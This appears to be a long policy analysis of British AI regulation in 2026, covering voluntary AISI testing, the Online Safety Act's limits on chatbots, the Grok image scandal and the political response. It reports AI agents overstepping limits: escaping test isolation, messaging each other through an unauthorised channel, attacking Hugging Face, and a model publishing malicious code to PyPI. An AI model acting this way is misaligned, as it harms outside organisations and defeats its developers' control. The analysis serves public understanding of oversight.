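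These are useful undertakings, and ignoring an AISI warning would badly damage a company. But the company decides whether the evidence is convincing, and it does so when it has the most to lose from a delay. AISI can produce that evidence only about models it has been able to test. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee also heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

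Publication is another weak point. AISI chose to disclose the July incident, but no statute required it to, and none protects it if a developer insists that a finding is confidential. The testing terms are not known to be public, so the published results may be a fair sample of AISI's findings or only those that both sides were willing to release.

Narayan's coverage figures also concern only three companies. He did not mention any Chinese developer, or Meta or xAI, which at Bletchley had both supported the testing of new models. A legal duty would cover companies that have been slower to cooperate, provided they do business in Britain. It would be harder to apply to developers that publish their models for anyone to copy, though AISI can test those models without permission once they are released.

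Cooperation can continue under a statute. Banks and drug companies talk constantly to their regulators, often informally, knowing that the regulator could compel them if they stopped. But giving AISI itself powers to punish might make developers guarded with it, which is why the Commons committee wants a separate regulator to hold the powers while AISI supplies the technical evidence. Ministers had not accepted that proposal by early December. In August, after the July incident, Narayan defended the voluntary system and again declined to rule out putting it on a legal footing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

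Burnham has since extended the voluntary model. On 30 November, after receiving a letter from AISI about the growing risks, he offered AI companies independent evaluations by the institute and made its expertise available to other countries, 10 Downing Street announced. AISI is also to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. More governments may therefore come to rely on its tests, but companies can still decide which models to submit.

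## How did the Online Safety Act become law, and how far does it reach AI?

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media companies, search engines and pornography sites to protect people in Britain from illegal content, and children from harmful content. The Conservatives took six years to turn a consultation paper into law, under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. Slow progress and ministerial turnover therefore do not by themselves stop a technology bill from becoming law. Parliament designed the Act mainly for sites where people share posts with each other, and ministers spent much of 2026 trying to extend it to AI.

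### From green paper to Royal Assent

Theresa May's government published its Internet Safety Strategy, a green paper (an early consultation document), in October 2017. It relied on voluntary measures, including a code of practice for social media companies and a levy they would agree to pay. In May 2018 Matt Hancock, then culture secretary, told the BBC that only four of the 14 companies he had invited to talks had turned up, and the government announced that it would legislate instead.

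The Online Harms White Paper, published in April 2019, proposed a statutory duty of care enforced by an independent regulator. Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, had developed the idea for the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation. They borrowed it from health and safety law, which requires whoever runs a workplace to take reasonable care of the people in it. A regulator would judge whether a company's systems were safe rather than rule on individual posts.

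Boris Johnson's government said in February 2020 that it was inclined to put Ofcom, the communications regulator, in charge of regulating online harms, and published a draft bill in May 2021. A joint committee of MPs and peers, chaired by the Conservative MP Damian Collins, then examined the draft for about five months. Its witnesses included Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had leaked the company's research on harm to teenagers. Ministers adopted several of the committee's ideas and introduced a larger bill in March 2022, which also covered commercial pornography sites and fraudulent advertising.

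Johnson announced his resignation in July, just before MPs began the report stage, and ministers postponed the rest of the debate on the bill until there was a new prime minister. Kemi Badenoch, one of the candidates to succeed him, said the government should not be "legislating for hurt feelings". Liz Truss promised to go ahead with the bill and make some changes to protect free speech, but she left office in October before it returned to the Commons. Rishi Sunak's government brought it back in December. Peers worked on it for much of 2023, and it received Royal Assent on 26 October, the last day of the parliamentary session.

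### What kept the bill alive

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, took her own life in November 2017, a month after the green paper. In January 2019, three months before the white paper, her father, Ian Russell, began speaking publicly about the material she had seen on social media. The inquest ended on 30 September 2022, while the bill was stalled. According to Instagram's records, she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 items in her last six months, about 2,100 of them related to suicide, self-harm or depression. The coroner found that this kind of content had contributed to her death in more than a minimal way.

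Campaigners had long argued that online content harmed children, but companies could reply that the research was inconclusive. After hearing sworn evidence from the companies, the coroner reached a finding about one child and specific products, which made it harder for ministers to describe the harm as hypothetical.

Children's charities continued to press for legislation between such moments. The National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children campaigned for a statutory regulator from 2018. Beeban Kidron, the peer who later led the revolt over copyright, had founded 5Rights, a charity concerned with how digital services treat children. In the Lords, she worked with bereaved parents, and ministers eventually agreed to let Ofcom obtain information about a dead child's internet use for a coroner.

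Labour mostly complained that the bill was late and too weak, so the government had little to fear from the opposition if it went ahead. The main risk came from Conservatives, some of whom thought the bill threatened free speech. Nearly 50 others wanted it to be tougher and backed an amendment that would have allowed courts to jail senior managers who failed to protect children. Sunak gave way to them in January 2023.

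The free speech dispute centred on content that was "legal but harmful" to adults. The 2022 bill would have made the largest platforms assess the risks of such content, in categories that ministers would define, and explain in their terms of service how they would treat it. Platforms could have left the content up, but critics expected them to remove too much to avoid trouble. In November 2022 Michelle Donelan, the culture secretary, dropped these duties. Platforms would instead have to apply their own terms consistently and give adults tools to filter what they saw. The protections for children stayed. Labour called this a serious weakening but still supported the legislation.

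Donelan saved the Online Safety Bill by removing its most disputed part. In June 2025, by contrast, Labour was reported to be adding the disputed issue of copyright to its AI bill, whose testing duty few people opposed.

### How the Act works

The Act covers search engines and services on which users post and share content, such as social networks, forums and dating apps (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, House of Commons Library, 2026). Pornography publishers have a separate duty to check their visitors' ages. A foreign service is covered if it has links with the United Kingdom, such as a significant number of British users, so an American company has the same duties as a British one. Parliament therefore had a tested answer to the objection that frontier developers are foreign, at least for products available in Britain.

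Each company must assess the risk that illegal content will appear on its service and the harm it could do, then take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. It must act against "priority offences", which include terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud, without waiting for complaints. It must also assess the risks of any significant change to the service before making it. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also assess content that is legal but harmful to them, such as material that promotes eating disorders.

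Ofcom writes codes of practice on how to meet these duties. A company that follows the code counts as complying, and one that uses another method must be able to show that it works. For example, Ofcom recommended that platforms use hash matching, which compares uploads with a database of known illegal images, to stop people sharing intimate images without consent. Ofcom expected platforms to have this technology or something equally effective from 30 September 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026).

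Ofcom can change the codes without a new Act. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) contains amendments that Ofcom submitted to ministers on 16 November. They would require services to ban users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material, and would require some services to look for illegal images that nobody has catalogued yet. Ofcom expects the amendments to take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves, according to CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* (2026). Having this system already in place makes Narayan's worry about "static" regulation easier to answer.

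However, the system was slow to start. Ofcom had to consult on the first codes before companies could be expected to follow them. The duties on illegal content came into force in March 2025, 17 months after Royal Assent, and the duties to protect children followed at the end of July. Woodhouse expects full implementation by mid-2027, nearly ten years after the green paper.

Ofcom can demand information, fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and ask a court to block a service in Britain. Its fines so far have been much smaller. In September 2026 it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site then introduced the checks (Ofcom, 2026). The government's consultation document *Growing up in the online world* recorded investigations into companies responsible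 for more than 90 services. Ofcom has shown it can change the behaviour of small sites. Doing the same to a company the size of X is a harder test, and that case was still open in the autumn of 2026.

### Why some chatbots fall outside the Act

Ministers introduced the Online Safety Bill in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The drafters had considered automated accounts that post on social networks, but not millions of people talking privately to a chatbot.

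Ofcom explained how the Act applied to generative AI in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (November 2024). The letter followed the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Ofcom had also learned that users of a chatbot platform had created chatbots imitating dead children, including Molly Russell. The Act covered that platform because users made the chatbots available to each other, which made it a user-to-user service like any social network.

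A chatbot can also be in scope because it searches several websites or databases to answer questions, which makes it a search service, or because it can generate pornography, which triggers the age-check duty. The Act does not apply to a chatbot that does none of these things, as Ofcom (2026) explained in February. Even when a chatbot is in scope, the duties on illegal content do not cover an unlawful image if the chatbot creates it without searching the web and the user cannot share it with other users of the service.

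People have disagreed about the size of this gap. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, a peer described a test in which the Online Safety Act Network, a group that follows the Act's implementation, opened a ChatGPT account as a 13-year-old. Within two minutes the chatbot was discussing self-harm and eating disorders, and within 40 minutes it had given information about overdoses. The peer concluded that the Act missed personalised chatbots. In *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the July response to the consultation, DSIT replied in effect that the Act already covered most of the chatbots that children use most.

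Both claims may be right. ChatGPT can search the web, which brings the service into scope, but on Ofcom's reading, answers the model produces without searching may still be unregulated. A child could receive both kinds of answer in one conversation. One test with an invented user is little evidence of how often such answers occur, but it shows that a well-known product could give them.

According to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 81 per cent of children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64 per cent of adults in a separate survey. Nine per cent of the children who used chatbots had turned to them for company or someone to talk to. The survey of about 2,000 children was carried out in August and September 2026.

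### The Grok scandal

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now called SpaceXAI), has its own app and an account on Musk's social network X that answers users in public. Around the new year of 2026, people used that account to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, which then appeared on X. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the week from 25 December and found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of the material, Computer Weekly (2026) reported. The figure indicates the scale of the practice but not how many of the images were criminal, because "minimal attire" is not a legal category.

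Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It had clear grounds, because an image posted on a social network is content that users share, whether a person or a machine made it. Ofcom was investigating whether X had assessed the risk, tried to prevent the images from spreading and removed them quickly.

Ofcom could not do the same for the separate Grok app, although the same model could make the same picture in both places. On 3 February it said that the way the Act treats chatbots prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images in the app, and that it could only consider whether the app needed age checks for pornography.

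Ministers responded quickly to the outcry. The Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025 had already made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, but the government had not brought the offence into force. It did so on 6 February 2026, as Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) recounts. Ten days later Starmer promised to make all chatbot providers obey the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content.

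Ofcom's case against X has moved more slowly. On 14 October, Ofcom reported that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. Nine months into the case, it had not issued a provisional decision, which X would have the right to respond to before a final one. During the investigation, Ofcom found that some accounts without verified ages could access pornography on X, and X fixed the problem.

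In January, SpaceXAI blocked Grok app users from creating images of real people in revealing clothes. It later stopped people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with the app's image generator, and prevented its "companion" chatbots from holding sexually explicit conversations with British users. The early restrictions did not work completely. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters had found Grok still making sexualised images even when users told it that the subjects had not consented.

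Ofcom secured the restrictions on the app by talking to the company, much as AISI gets access to models. But Ofcom had leverage that AISI lacks. It could threaten an investigation into age checks, it was already investigating X, which belongs to the same group, and ministers were publicly promising to extend its powers.

### What Parliament and ministers added in 2026

The government used the Crime and Policing Bill to address the chatbot problem. On 18 March the Lords voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. In *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), RPC expected ministers to resist because they preferred to extend the Online Safety Act's regulatory regime. The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April.

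Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks that illegal AI-generated content poses to people in Britain. They can also address the use of AI services to commit or assist priority offences. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if that is only a small part of the service. Ministers may give such services the same duties as social networks to assess risks and deal with illegal content, and may give Ofcom the same powers to investigate and fine them. The regulations can cover foreign services with links to the UK.

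All of this depends on ministers using the power and Parliament approving the regulations. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) concluded that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating chatbots. On 24 November, nine months after Starmer's promise, Ofcom still described the new duties on chatbot providers as something the government planned. Section 249 gives ministers until 31 December 2026 to lay either draft regulations or a report on their progress. Peers and MPs secured a similar reporting duty on copyright in 2025, and the resulting report set out no policy, though on chatbots ministers have at least chosen one.

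The government acted more directly against tools made for abuse. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the two ministers explained that the government was banning "nudification" tools, which generate fake nude pictures of real people, partly in response to an amendment from the Conservative peer Gabby Bertin. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence for individuals or companies to make, adapt or supply one. A related offence covers generators of child sexual abuse images and carries a maximum sentence of five years, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

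Osborne Clarke points out that earlier law punished people for the abuse images but did not cover a model fine-tuned to produce them. The new offence makes the model itself illegal, even if it has never been used. This is a rare British law that targets a model rather than its output. But it concerns models adapted for one criminal purpose, and a general-purpose model that people misuse would be a much harder case. Ministers are also bringing the Act into force in stages, so prosecutors may not yet be able to use every offence in it.

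The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, passed on the same day in April, goes further for children by allowing ministers to restrict their access to online services and to particular features. In June the government announced a ban on social media for under-16s, which it expects to begin in spring 2027. It also plans to keep under-18s away from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, and to require other chatbots to remove sexualised features and impose regular breaks for children. DSIT promised the further regulations by July 2027. Chatbots typically used in business or customer service will be exempt.

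In September Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, updated MPs on the government's dealings with Apple and Google over nude images on children's phones. The government had given the industry three months in June to produce plans, and Nandy said the results were a step forward but "do not meet the scale of this crisis". She therefore committed the government to primary legislation, which it would reconsider if the companies solved the problem first, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). Ministers have never set frontier developers a deadline of this kind, and they have announced no consequence if the voluntary arrangement with AISI fails.

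Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which advises companies on these rules, complained of "often rushed moving of the goalposts" as the regime grew, and thought that concerns for privacy and free speech had lost ground since the Act passed. That is a reasonable warning about laws made in response to scandals. The complaint also suggests that once the Online Safety Act existed, a government under pressure could extend it within months.

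### An illegal image and an escaped model

If a company's model makes a sexual image of a real woman without her consent, the legal result depends on where the model makes the image and who can see it. A different case is a model that escapes its test environment during the company's pre-release testing and attacks another organisation's computers, which is close to what Mythos 5 attempted in AISI's July tests.

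| What happens | Duties under online safety law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model posts the image on a social network | The network must have assessed the risk, limited the spread and removed the image | In force since March 2025 |
| The model shows the image only to the user who asked for it, without searching the web | None concerning illegal content; age checks if the service can produce pornography | Ministers have a power to add duties but have not used it |
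| Somebody builds or supplies a tool for making such images | A criminal offence for the maker or supplier | Passed in April 2026, in an Act that takes effect in stages |
| The model escapes from a test and attacks another organisation | None on the developer | Ministers have no evident power to add any |

The user who asks for the image commits an offence in every relevant case, but in the private case the company that built and ran the model has no duty to prevent it. Section 248 would allow ministers to close that gap.

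The power would not help with the escaped model. It concerns internet services, illegal content and the use of such services for priority offences, but a model under test is not yet a service offered to the public, and the damage comes from its actions rather than from images or text. The list of priority offences that Parliament passed in 2023 does not include hacking under the Computer Misuse Act. Ministers also may not use the power to change the Online Safety Act's definition of harm, which covers physical and psychological harm to people but not damage to a company's servers.

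There are partial exceptions. If the model posted malicious code on a public site such as GitHub, the site might have duties concerning that post, but the developer would have no duty to contain the model. If a released chatbot coached a terrorist in making weapons, ministers could regulate it under section 248, because terrorism offences are on the priority list. Frontier testing also looks for this danger, so the two kinds of law overlap on misuse, but they barely overlap on the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes.

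Extending the existing duties to AI services could also create something like a check before release. Social networks must already assess the risks of a significant change before making it, and in October Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed a feature called Instagram Instants before launching it. A chatbot provider under the same duty might have to assess the risk of illegal content before switching its users to a new model. But the provider would carry out the assessment itself, without any outside testing of the model.

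### How the two routes compare

The ban on sexually explicit deepfakes, which Labour had promised alongside the frontier rules, became law within a year of the election and took effect in February 2026. It moved faster than the frontier rules partly because it is easier to make an act a crime than to design duties for companies. But the offence went unused for more than seven months until the Grok scandal, which suggests that visible victims still matter after Parliament has passed a law.

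The evidence of harm from AI-generated abuse images differs in kind from the evidence about frontier models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and helps remove images of child sexual abuse, assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in the whole of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). Better detection may explain part of such increases, as Debi Fry of the research institute Childlight cautioned about her own institute's larger figures. Even so, analysts have looked at and classified each image. The worst dangers of frontier models have not happened, so the case for a frontier law rests on measurements of what models can do. These are good evidence of a risk, but they do not put ministers under pressure from bereaved families.

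Online safety also had older and better-known supporters. The children's charities had millions of sympathisers and long experience of Whitehall, and nobody could accuse the bereaved parents of wanting to hold back a rival company. Frontier safety had some committed parliamentarians and small campaign groups such as ControlAI, founded in 2023. Polls showed large majorities for AI regulation, but answering a poll puts less pressure on MPs than writing to them about a child.

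From 2020 the online safety bill also had a prospective regulator, Ofcom, which could hire staff, advise ministers and draft codes while Parliament was still debating the bill, and which had an interest in its success. As far as is publicly known, nobody in government has been preparing to enforce a frontier AI law in this way. The difference still matters now that the Online Safety Act has passed, because each new scandal about chatbots or images can lead to a new duty for Ofcom.

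The time taken over the frontier bill does not yet look unusual. The Conservatives took 43 months to get from their 2017 green paper to a draft online safety bill, and the same timetable would have Labour publishing a draft frontier bill in January 2028. But within 30 months of the green paper, the Conservatives had published a white paper, consulted on it, and come close to naming the regulator. Labour had published no equivalents for frontier AI 30 months after its manifesto.

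## What made AI safety a pressing political question in 2026?

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week. By 30 November he was telling MPs that the technology had reached a tipping point. In between, AI agents broke into real companies' systems, a researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest, and a cyberattack led the biggest-spending government department to take down its online services. Before these events, an organised campaign and favourable polls had barely moved the government. Ministers changed their public position soon after the events, but none of these pressures produced a frontier AI bill.

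### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

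OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to keep them isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The victim, the company responsible and outside investigators have all described the break-in, so there is little doubt that it happened. It is less certain why the agents did it. METR thought they seemed to be trying to work out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

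On 30 July Anthropic said that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, the earliest in April. One of the models, Mythos 5, published malicious code on PyPI, a public software library, and the code ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported. On 4 August AISI announced its own test failures from July. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites.

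The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in its November report that such incidents, including agents that had "accessed government systems", had damaged public trust. If the MPs meant the OpenAI case, their claim goes further than the Associated Press's report, since probing a website does not necessarily mean getting into it.

On 4 September Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face break-in. She asked what it implied for Britain's safety framework, whether companies had to report such incidents, and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough. She also raised a concern that Matt Clifford, the former government adviser, had accepted "a global lobbying role".

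By the autumn, these incidents had strengthened the argument for legislating, because they were good evidence that developers could lose control of their models during testing. But the bill Labour planned in 2024 might not have prevented any of them. It would have made companies give their models to AISI, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped while their own developer was testing them. To deal with such escapes, a law would need rules on how companies contain models inside their laboratories and a duty to report failures. The committee listed both as gaps in British protection.

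### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, suffered a cyberattack on 26 November. It took its online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. Martin (2026) reported in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that the services were still down on 1 December. The department had found no evidence that customers' data had been lost, although some of the affected systems held personal data.

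The government's statements about AI's part in the attack were inconsistent. Burnham first told the Liaison Committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the attackers had used AI tools, then, in the same answer, presented this as confirmed. Downing Street kept to the weaker wording that day. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told the Commons that his department believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI.

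The government had not named a suspect, the tools involved or the agency that assessed that AI was used. Nor had it said whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the assessment should not be mistaken for a completed forensic finding. The attack did happen, but outsiders cannot yet check the official judgement that it involved AI.

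Wider evidence makes that judgement plausible. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some used software that lets a model plan an intrusion, run ordinary hacking tools and adjust its next attempt. Burnham told MPs that the centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no figures, and organisations may have become more likely to suspect AI and report it.

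The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Better cyber defences would help against such attacks whichever model the attackers used, while a duty on frontier developers would help only if the attackers relied on a model it covered. Nobody has publicly identified the model used against the DWP, if there was one.

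### The campaign and the polls

By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had joined the campaign group ControlAI's call for tighter rules. They included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith. ControlAI's backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM. Jonathan Berry, a former Conservative AI minister, separately called for binding global rules with "tripwires" that would trigger testing of very powerful models and require them to have off switches.

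In Britain, ControlAI wants a statutory regulator that would license frontier developers. Many who share its concerns have also pressed for an international ban on superintelligence. The December LabourList article, written by a signatory of an open letter calling for such a ban, argued that Britain was well placed to lead the negotiations because AISI had inspired similar institutes elsewhere. After Burnham took office, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece in PoliticsHome, made the same case to his government.

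Starmer's ministers did not change their position in response to the December campaign, and DSIT insisted that AI was already regulated. In the same week, City AM reported, Liz Kendall said she was "especially worried" about teenagers using chatbots and ordered a review of gaps in the Online Safety Act. Within five months Parliament had given ministers new powers over chatbots. The frontier campaign had the support of a former defence secretary and a number of peers, but the King's Speech in May 2026 included no AI bill. The campaign may have had a slower effect, by ensuring that some MPs and peers already understood the issue when the incidents began.

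Public opinion had long been on the campaigners' side, although the figures need careful reading because pollsters have asked very different questions. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September 2026, after a week of warnings about the technology and a decade of earlier surveys. In 2016 YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 5 per cent chose robots or AI. This rose to 7 per cent in February 2022 and 17 per cent in 2023, still far behind nuclear war (55 per cent), climate change (38 per cent) and pandemics (29 per cent).

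In December 2025 YouGov asked 1,287 UK adults how concerned they were that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Three-quarters were concerned, including 29 per cent who were very concerned. The apparent fourfold rise since the older poll is at least partly due to a change in the question, because the older poll limited people to three answers from a list that included nuclear war. On 10 September 2026 YouGov changed the wording again, asking whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred could reasonably give either answer.

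In a September Opinium poll for LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, 69 per cent of adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6 per cent wanted less. Thirty-seven per cent wanted companies to pause development of the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and 18 per cent wanted them to stop altogether. Almost a quarter said "doomsday" warnings about AI had led them to use it less or give it up.

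Public First also tested the objection about growth in a poll for Politico, which surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries between 13 and 15 September. According to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, about 53 per cent of Britons would accept their country falling behind in exchange for safer and more responsible AI, compared with 43 per cent of people in France.

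These majorities did not make AI a leading issue for voters. In June 2026 the Office for National Statistics (2026) found that people most often mentioned the cost of living (88 per cent), the NHS (78 per cent) and the economy (70 per cent) as important issues. When asked how AI might harm them, 81 per cent mentioned difficulty telling whether news was fake, 77 per cent the use of their data without consent, and 63 per cent cybercrime. Of these, only cybercrime has much to do with frontier testing. A government guided by these answers would be more likely to write a combined law than the narrow one Labour had promised.

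Ministers already knew that the public wanted tighter rules. In late 2025, YouGov polling found large majorities in favour of an AI regulator and statutory powers for AISI, but the King's Speech five months later left the bill out. Public opinion is unlikely to have forced a change in autumn 2026, since similar opinion had not done so that spring.

### Warnings from inside the industry

At the end of July more than 1,200 employees of the large American laboratories signed a letter asking for international coordination and slower development of the most advanced systems, Clubic reported. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI development was out of control. That month Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who remained at the company, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

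Hubinger's figure is one expert's judgement, and no experiment can confirm it, but it carried weight because of where he worked. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested, which makes a commercial motive less likely but does not make his forecast more accurate. In November Coxon made a prediction that can be checked sooner. He told the BBC's Newsnight that there would be a large number of hacking incidents in 2027, some of them extremely severe, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

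The companies' leaders were also asking for rules. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation of AI safety, Reuters reported. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued for slowing the AI race. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported it. In November Amodei published a second part, which set out principles for legislation. He wanted risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators and a way to manage the pace of development.

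Mistral, a French developer that competes with both companies, accused them of using the recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. It has a commercial interest in making this argument, but such rules could have that effect. A company with thousands of staff can absorb the cost of audits and licences more easily than a start-up, and a rule that makes it harder to release models for anyone to download would hurt firms whose business depends on such releases. Warnings about extreme danger can also advertise a product's power. A quarter of French respondents in the Politico survey thought insiders' talk of extinction was a marketing ploy, although nearly half thought it was sincere.

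OpenAI made its call two weeks after it and METR published accounts of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A company in that position benefits from appearing to welcome rules. But a duty to report incidents or admit outside evaluators would apply first to the largest developers, so self-interest cannot explain everything they proposed.

The companies' conduct towards AISI is better evidence of how far they supported regulation. ITPro reported that by 25 September Anthropic had twice in a month declined to give the institute a model, the second time reportedly because the White House had asked it and OpenAI to wait. A company that sincerely favours regulation by its own government may still be unable or unwilling to submit to Britain's.

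### What ministers did after each event

Prime Minister Burnham's tone changed during September. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked him at Prime Minister's Questions about the report that Anthropic had withheld its model, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Later that month he told the United Nations that cooperation on AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency.

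| When | Pressure | What ministers did next |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | More than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI | DSIT answered that AI was already regulated |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview showed new hacking ability | Ministers warned businesses about AI cyber threats; the May King's Speech had no AI bill |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that agents had attacked real targets | Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a statute |
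| September 2026 | Hubinger and Coxon gave their warnings; Anthropic left AISI out of testing | Burnham acknowledged a national security risk and made AI a G20 priority |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI paused training after its agents probed American government sites | In October ministers proposed adding a clause on AI companies to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |

The order of events does not prove what caused what, and causes are especially hard to separate in September, when the resignation, the withheld model, the executives' appeals and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' call for legislation all came within a fortnight. The loss of access to Mythos 5.1 may have mattered more to ministers than warnings of extinction, because it undermined Narayan's argument that Britain could see new models without a statute.

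The spring is a clearer case, because ministers then faced a new technical danger without much public alarm. On 15 April Kendall and the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told business leaders in a letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that new models could increasingly do hacking work that once required rare expertise. They asked the business leaders, as likely victims of attacks, to change how they responded. Four weeks later the government published a legislative programme that placed no new duty on the companies building the models.

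The clause proposed in October shows that incidents could lead to some legislation. Ministers were willing to treat AI as a cyber security problem, for which they already had a bill in Parliament, before they were willing to regulate frontier developers in their own right.

### AISI's letter and Burnham's statement

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could one day build more capable AI with no human involvement (recursive self-improvement).

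The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to oversee and control them. Existing safety techniques had "significant limitations", and there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The directors also warned that signs of self-improvement might appear only after the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which cited Politico. If they are right, a government that waits for clear evidence could act too late.

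Burnham read two passages to the Liaison Committee the next day and added that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, attributed those words to the letter, but the transcript published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that they were the prime minister's own comment on it. His comment sounded more confident than the passages he had quoted.

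The letter came from inside government, since AISI is a government body. Downing Street published its announcement and the letter ten minutes apart, so the statement had been in preparation before Burnham spoke. He told the committee that he had taken considerable advice, and that his intervention had come from AISI, other leaders and conversations with the laboratories, including Anthropic, adding that "even they are becoming worried".

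That account fits the dates better than the explanation by Tom Ough, an UnHerd writer quoted in The Week, that it took the DWP attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". Burnham had made AI a G20 priority two months earlier. The attack gave him a British example four days before the hearing and probably added urgency, but an international agreement on frontier safety is a more natural response to the warnings from AISI and the companies than to an intrusion by unknown hackers.

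Burnham proposed four principles:

- **Control:** people can make AI do what they want, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency:** developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts check how developers manage the risks, and might work inside the laboratories.
- **AI for good:** developers build for public benefit and keep powerful models away from bad actors.

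Burnham's four principles show industry influence. According to ANI, Amodei proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, Anthropic committed itself to the idea, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Byrne told Burnham that the principles also echoed the report by Byrne's committee. But the MPs had asked for statutory access to models and a power to halt their deployment, which the principles do not mention.

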